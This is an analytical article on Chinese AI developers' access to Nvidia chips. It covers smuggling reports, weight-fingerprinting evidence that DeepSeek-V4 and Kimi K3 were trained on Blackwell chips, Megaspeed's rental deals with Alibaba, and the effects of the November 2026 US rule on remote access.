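According to Tom's Hardware, smugglers prefer eight-chip servers to Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks because the servers are smaller and easier to hide. Buyers therefore get Blackwell's faster processors and memory but not the 72-chip network that speeds up text generation.

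Nvidia was developing software to track the location of its Blackwell chips, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder. If customers had to use it, smuggled chips would be much harder to operate undetected, even after they were installed.

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information, citing six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The sources said that the chips first went to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

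According to DigiTimes, the alleged scheme used shell companies in Southeast Asia to build complete data centres. After these passed inspections by Nvidia's server partners, the companies allegedly dismantled the servers, and couriers carried the chips across borders in suitcases.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called the idea "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip. Its reply concerned the method of smuggling and did not rule out that DeepSeek had Blackwells. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

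In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official repeated part of the claim, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and that these were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

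The official was unnamed and offered no evidence, so the statement adds little support, although Reuters called it confirmation by the US government. The government may have had its own intelligence or relied on some of the same people as The Information.

#### Traces in the published weights

Technical evidence followed in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the weights that DeepSeek and other developers had published. Before training, software fills a new model with random numbers. The chip divides this work among its processors, so the pattern of numbers depends partly on how many processors it has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern.

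The researchers searched for the combination of starting number and chip layout that best reproduced those traces. V3 matched Hopper, as expected. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. In a search of this size, chance would produce a match of about 8 standard deviations, while the weakest of the main Blackwell matches was 49 standard deviations.

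This is strong evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells to create V4's initial weights. DeepSeek probably used them for much of the training too, since a developer has little reason to start a model on one type of chip and train it on another. The result also makes it unlikely that DeepSeek pretrained V4 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The researchers estimated that V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, which is compatible with the "several thousand" The Information reported.

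Unemployment Labs does not claim to know where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which would leave the same traces as smuggled chips. V4-Flash's match is more consistent with smuggling than V4-Pro's, because the B200 and B300 come in the eight-chip servers that smugglers reportedly prefer, while Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in 72-chip racks that weigh more than a tonne.

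### Smuggled chips and other open-weight models

No public evidence shows that any named open-weight model was trained on smuggled chips. The claim that DeepSeek used smuggled chips for V4 still rests on unnamed sources. Prosecutors have charged people who allegedly moved the chips, but none of the charges described above identifies a model trained on them.

Some of the chips probably went to buyers who do not develop open-weight models. The indictment of Ho and the other three alleges that the Chinese military wanted the chips for weapons design. Reporters have also found B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, and Nvidia chip purchases by universities on American blacklists (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). A national total for smuggled chips is therefore a poor guide to how many any one developer received.

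Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the case most similar to V4. Unemployment Labs found that K3's weights matched the GB200 or GB300, which supports the US government's claim that Moonshot used Blackwells but not its claim that the company bought some of them. MiniMax-M3, released in June 2026, matched the B200 or B300, but where the chips were located is also uncertain.

The newest Qwen and GLM models that Unemployment Labs could test matched Hopper chips. This does not show whether Alibaba and Z.ai used smuggled chips, because the method cannot distinguish an H800 bought legally in 2023 from a smuggled H100.

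## Renting Nvidia chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, but those chips may have been outside China. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese developer could generally rent such chips abroad from a non-Chinese company without an American licence.

### Training a model from another country

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen wants to use 2,000 H100s. A cloud company fills a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore, with Nvidia servers and rents them to the developer. The developer's engineers log in over the internet, upload the training text and start training the model. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data as they work, but only with other chips in the same data centre.

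Training a model on rented chips abroad requires moving relatively little data across the border. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would occupy about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A connection carrying 10 gigabits per second could upload them in about 13 hours and send back the 671 gigabytes of finished weights in nine minutes. V3's pretraining took 54 days, so these transfers would have added about 1% to the time.

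Distance is not a serious problem for serving users either. Johor is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, and light travels that far through optical fibre in about 13 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the delay, even over a less direct route.

American law allowed such rentals because BIS's definition of an export did not cover them. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a chip abroad or letting a foreign customer download controlled software is an export, but a customer who only logs in receives neither the chip nor the software.

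The cloud company still had to obtain the chips lawfully, but it could buy them without a licence in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia if neither it nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Chinese companies came to dominate South-east Asia's market for rented AI computing, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

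BIS had required licences for chip exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, but by 2026 some exporters were unsure whether it still did. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system, which gave exporters reason to wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

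BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified on 31 May that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could not buy H100s for a Malaysian data centre without one.

BIS presented this as existing law, not a new restriction. It also said genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". This allowance probably spared some Chinese subsidiaries that had bought chips during the year of uncertainty.

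The guidance did not mention renting. A subsidiary that could not buy chips could still rent them from another company, so the guidance gave Chinese companies one more reason to do so.

### Megaspeed's deals with Alibaba

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, rented computing power from Megaspeed. Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Free Malaysia Today (2026).

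In December 2026 Reuters described internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals. AsiaOne carried the report as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. The records list 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. A companion article, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), explains that the total includes deposits, loans, contract amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is neither Megaspeed's revenue nor the value of the chips it received.

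The largest entries connected with Alibaba are:

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refundable deposit for 615 systems, March 2025 | $2.12 billion |
| Refundable deposit for 440 Blackwell systems, March 2025 | $1.52 billion |
| Additional 44,820 petaflops of computing power, due by 28 February 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Agreement for 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
| 625 systems in Indonesia | About $340 million |

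Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered much of its hardware from Aivres, a Californian server maker. The chip counts below assume that each GB300 module is a standard rack of 72 chips and that each H100 or H200 server contains eight. The prices fit these assumptions.

| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 modules, with additional components | $940 million | 17,928 |
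| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,896 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 17,984 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,704 |
| 818 H200 servers | About $199 million | 6,544 |
| Total | About $2.5 billion | 70,056 |

If Aivres delivered everything, Speedmatrix received the processing power of about 97,000 H100s. That is nearly 48 times the cluster DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and more than Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

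Two of the orders match Alibaba's agreements exactly. One agreement covers 2,248 modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers. The other match takes a short calculation. A GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2.5 petaflops, so:

249 racks × 72 chips × 2.5 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

This is precisely the computing power that the $1.1 billion agreement added. Megaspeed therefore probably bought these machines to fulfil its contracts with Alibaba.

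Alibaba may also have financed some of the hardware. Its two large deposits, under an agreement that runs until March 2028, come to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's GB300 racks cost $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the additional components, so that amount would have paid for most or all of a rack.

A customer that prepays for machines and uses them for three years gets most of the benefits of owning them. This matters because, according to AsiaOne, the 2023 rules were also meant to curb shipments of chips that other companies acquired for Chinese firms. But cloud companies often ask large customers for long commitments and upfront payment, so the payments alone do not show that Megaspeed was buying for Alibaba unlawfully.

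Reuters could not establish which deals the companies completed, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the American licences that some of the deals may have required. The records show no hardware reaching China and do not identify the end users of the computing power. Alibaba could have used it for Qwen, its other products or its cloud customers.

One of those cloud customers was Moonshot, which reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 chips from Alibaba's cloud, although Alibaba disputed that they were H200s. The GB300 order would have provided nearly 18,000 chips by February 2026, five months before Moonshot announced K3. K3's weights also match the GB200 or GB300. The size, timing and chip type are all consistent with Moonshot having used the machines in that order, but they do not establish that it did.

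Rented capacity was a substantial part of Alibaba's AI spending. Reuters had reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing power in South-east Asia. That is close to 30 billion yuan, or nearly three months of capital spending under the three-year plan Alibaba announced in 2025. Outsiders who count only the chips in Alibaba's own data centres would miss this rented capacity.

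#### The Shanghai site and the blacklist

On 28 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. If the report is correct, this was smuggling rather than remote access, because someone had moved restricted chips into China. But Huang's link to the data centre does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed, which says she left in August 2025.

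The US government had blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex five days earlier because it was concerned they might divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputed Apex's listing and said the company had never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing and said it complied with US export controls. Neither company responded to Reuters' questions about the records.

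Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Neither company responded to Reuters. Nvidia said it follows the government's lists of prohibited customers. It also said it was still checking Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company.

Malaysia advised its data-centre operators almost immediately after the blacklisting not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). If the operators follow this advice, Alibaba could lose computing power it had arranged to use until 2028, whatever happens under the new rule.

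The New York Times had also reported that Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian company. Megaspeed's records contain an $897 million agreement with a YTL subsidiary for 96 megawatts of capacity over seven years, enough to power about 74,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. YTL Power said it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

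### The rush before the rule

BIS asked for comments on rented computing power in October 2023 but did not act for three years. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the subject more urgent. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

By early November, Moonshot was seeking more Nvidia chips through European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). It mainly wanted them for serving users but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The focus on serving users fits the shortage in July, when K3's popularity forced Moonshot to stop selling subscriptions.

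Nvidia was also imposing its own limit. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that non-Chinese customers had to account for 51% of Nvidia's partners' business. If Nvidia measured this in chips, a partner with 10,000 B200s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, nearly 15 times as many as the new rule would allow without a licence.

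The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that by 12 November, Chinese developers were hurrying to reserve overseas capacity because they expected new restrictions. Some were probably reserving more than they immediately needed, but the rush still suggests that developers did not expect to find equally good chips in China.

According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips inside China rather than abroad, which Moonshot disputed. At eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, too few to account for K3.

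### What the rule requires

The new rule removes much of the difference between how the controls treat buying chips and renting them. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, which was meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get around the existing controls.

Under the rule's main provision, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule sets the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million.

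BIS still controls the chips, but the licence requirement now depends on who will use them over the network. Some summaries describe this as treating remote access as an export, which is not quite accurate. Wiley writes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely abandoned its old position on cloud computing.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States before it existed. Suppose a French cloud company bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers and now wants to rent them all to Moonshot. It would need a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

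Two other provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share resources and workloads over a network count as one. A company cannot stay under the limit by dividing a single cluster between two buildings.
- A foreign manufacturer cannot escape the requirement by putting American chips in its own servers. Other US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this one does not.

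BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not formally ban large rentals. But BIS wrote that it wanted to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, so licences for large training clusters are unlikely.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips.

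BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users. The exemption helps ByteDance and Alibaba's shopping business, but not Moonshot or Z.ai. It may be hard to police because a company can run a language model on the same chips.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for a data centre with no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Companies headquartered in the US, or with a US parent company, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which gives these companies an advantage over local competitors.

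| Who receives the H100s | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian cloud company | Generally no licence | Licence needed |
| An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | Generally no licence | Licence needed if Chinese customers get more than 12 million TPP |
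| A French cloud company's data centre in France | Generally no licence | Licence needed if Chinese customers get more than 12 million TPP |

The legal status of the older rentals is still disputed. According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule contains several "contestable assertions" about past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects the 12 million limit and the method of adding data centres together to be among the main issues.

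### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number needed to reach the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese customers with up to 757 H100s without a licence, which is 37% of the number of chips in the cluster DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. For Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, the maximum is four full racks.

The limit appears to apply to a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If so, eight companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed it. Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

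At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, a developer using only 757 H100s would need:

| Training run | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all reported reinforcement learning work | 8 days |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | 14 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 5 months |
| GLM-5, pretraining | 10 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 14 months |

The limit would hardly have affected the reinforcement learning of 2025, since R1 and M1 each used only 512 H800s. It would make pretraining a model like V4-Pro impractically slow, because competitors would release better models before the run finished. Kimi K3 would have taken about 14 months to train, even if Moonshot had used no more text than it did for K2.

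A developer could rent 757 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, but this would not help much with pretraining, where the chips have to exchange data continually. It would be more useful for experiments and serving users, because separate groups of chips can run different experiments or process different users' requests.

Serving a popular model could still exceed the limit. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 H800s, or 28 million TPP, to serve V3 and R1. If it had rented the same chips abroad under the new rule, it would have needed at least three unconnected sites.

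The choice of chip matters too. The limit counts processing speed and ignores memory, as the 2023 thresholds did:

| Chip | Most that fit under the limit | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,403 | 4,800 TB/s |
| H100 | 757 | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 3,600 TB/s |
| B200 | 333 | 2,700 TB/s |

A company that rents chips to generate text could get more memory bandwidth within the limit from H200s than from the newer B200s. Old A100s would provide even more, but they use more electricity for the same work. The rule is therefore strictest for pretraining and leaves developers some room to serve users, much like the earlier rule that allowed the H20.

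### Expected delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported the first expected consequences for open-weight developers, based on forecasts from unnamed people familiar with the companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive no earlier than mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). K2 and K3 were released a year apart, so Moonshot's six-month figure presumably includes updated versions released between them.

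The forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on foreign data centres. If computing power alone determined how long a new model takes, then

new interval = old interval ÷ share of computing power that remains

An increase from six months to twelve would mean Moonshot had lost half of its computing power. Some work, such as preparing data, takes the same time however many chips a company has. If such work took two of the six months, the other four months of work would stretch to ten, which would mean a 60% loss of computing power. By this reasoning, at least half of the computing power Moonshot uses for development is abroad.

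That agrees with The Information's report, cited by KIberblick, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. But both reports rely on insiders, who could be the same people, so the agreement may mean little. Moonshot also has a reason to emphasise the damage while BIS is accepting comments on the rule. However, a company that hopes to raise money would not normally want investors to hear that its next model could be six months late.

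Moonshot might avoid the worst case by obtaining a licence, renting smaller amounts from several companies, or using more Chinese chips. Its current providers have until February to apply, so the rule may not have interrupted work already under way.

Z.ai was behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Those safeguards are separate from export controls.

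Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The same source said the new restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both this estimate and Moonshot's twelve-month figure are forecasts.

On 23 November, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two or three trillion parameters. If that is true, better methods can partly make up for the delay to Z.ai's larger model. But Z.ai made the claim when it had just missed its schedule and needed something to offer customers.

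The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* was bleaker, describing the restrictions on computing power and distillation as attacks on two methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The combination makes the effect of the chip rule hard to isolate, because a developer that loses access to a stronger model's answers may need more computing power to reach the same quality. If GLM-5.5 comes out in the spring, outsiders will not be able to tell how many weeks each restriction delayed it.

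### Data centres in search of customers

The effect on data centres is easier to observe. By 25 November, operators in Asia were offering capacity to American customers to replace Chinese demand. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said the operators were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*).

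Liquid Compute's price for renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. That is a small drop given the loss of some of the region's largest customers. Other customers may have taken up much of the capacity, or Chinese companies may still have been using it during the 90 days. The end-of-October price may also have been unusually high, because Chinese companies were hurrying to rent before any new restrictions.

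SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licences, so the total is an upper limit on the business data centres have lost so far.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Local operators have to find other customers and need American licences for their next chips. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls, so the Malaysian government has good reason to enforce the rule.

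SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and use foreign data centres mainly to serve them to users. Serving is easier to divide among small sites, so it would be easier to do within the limit. Training in China would require enough good chips there. SemiAnalysis believes that the restricted Nvidia chips already in the country use more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is enough to power over a million H100s. That is within the range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate but well above its central figure. If SemiAnalysis is right, and the chips are in large clusters whose owners are willing to share them, the rule will hurt developers less than Moonshot's forecast suggests.
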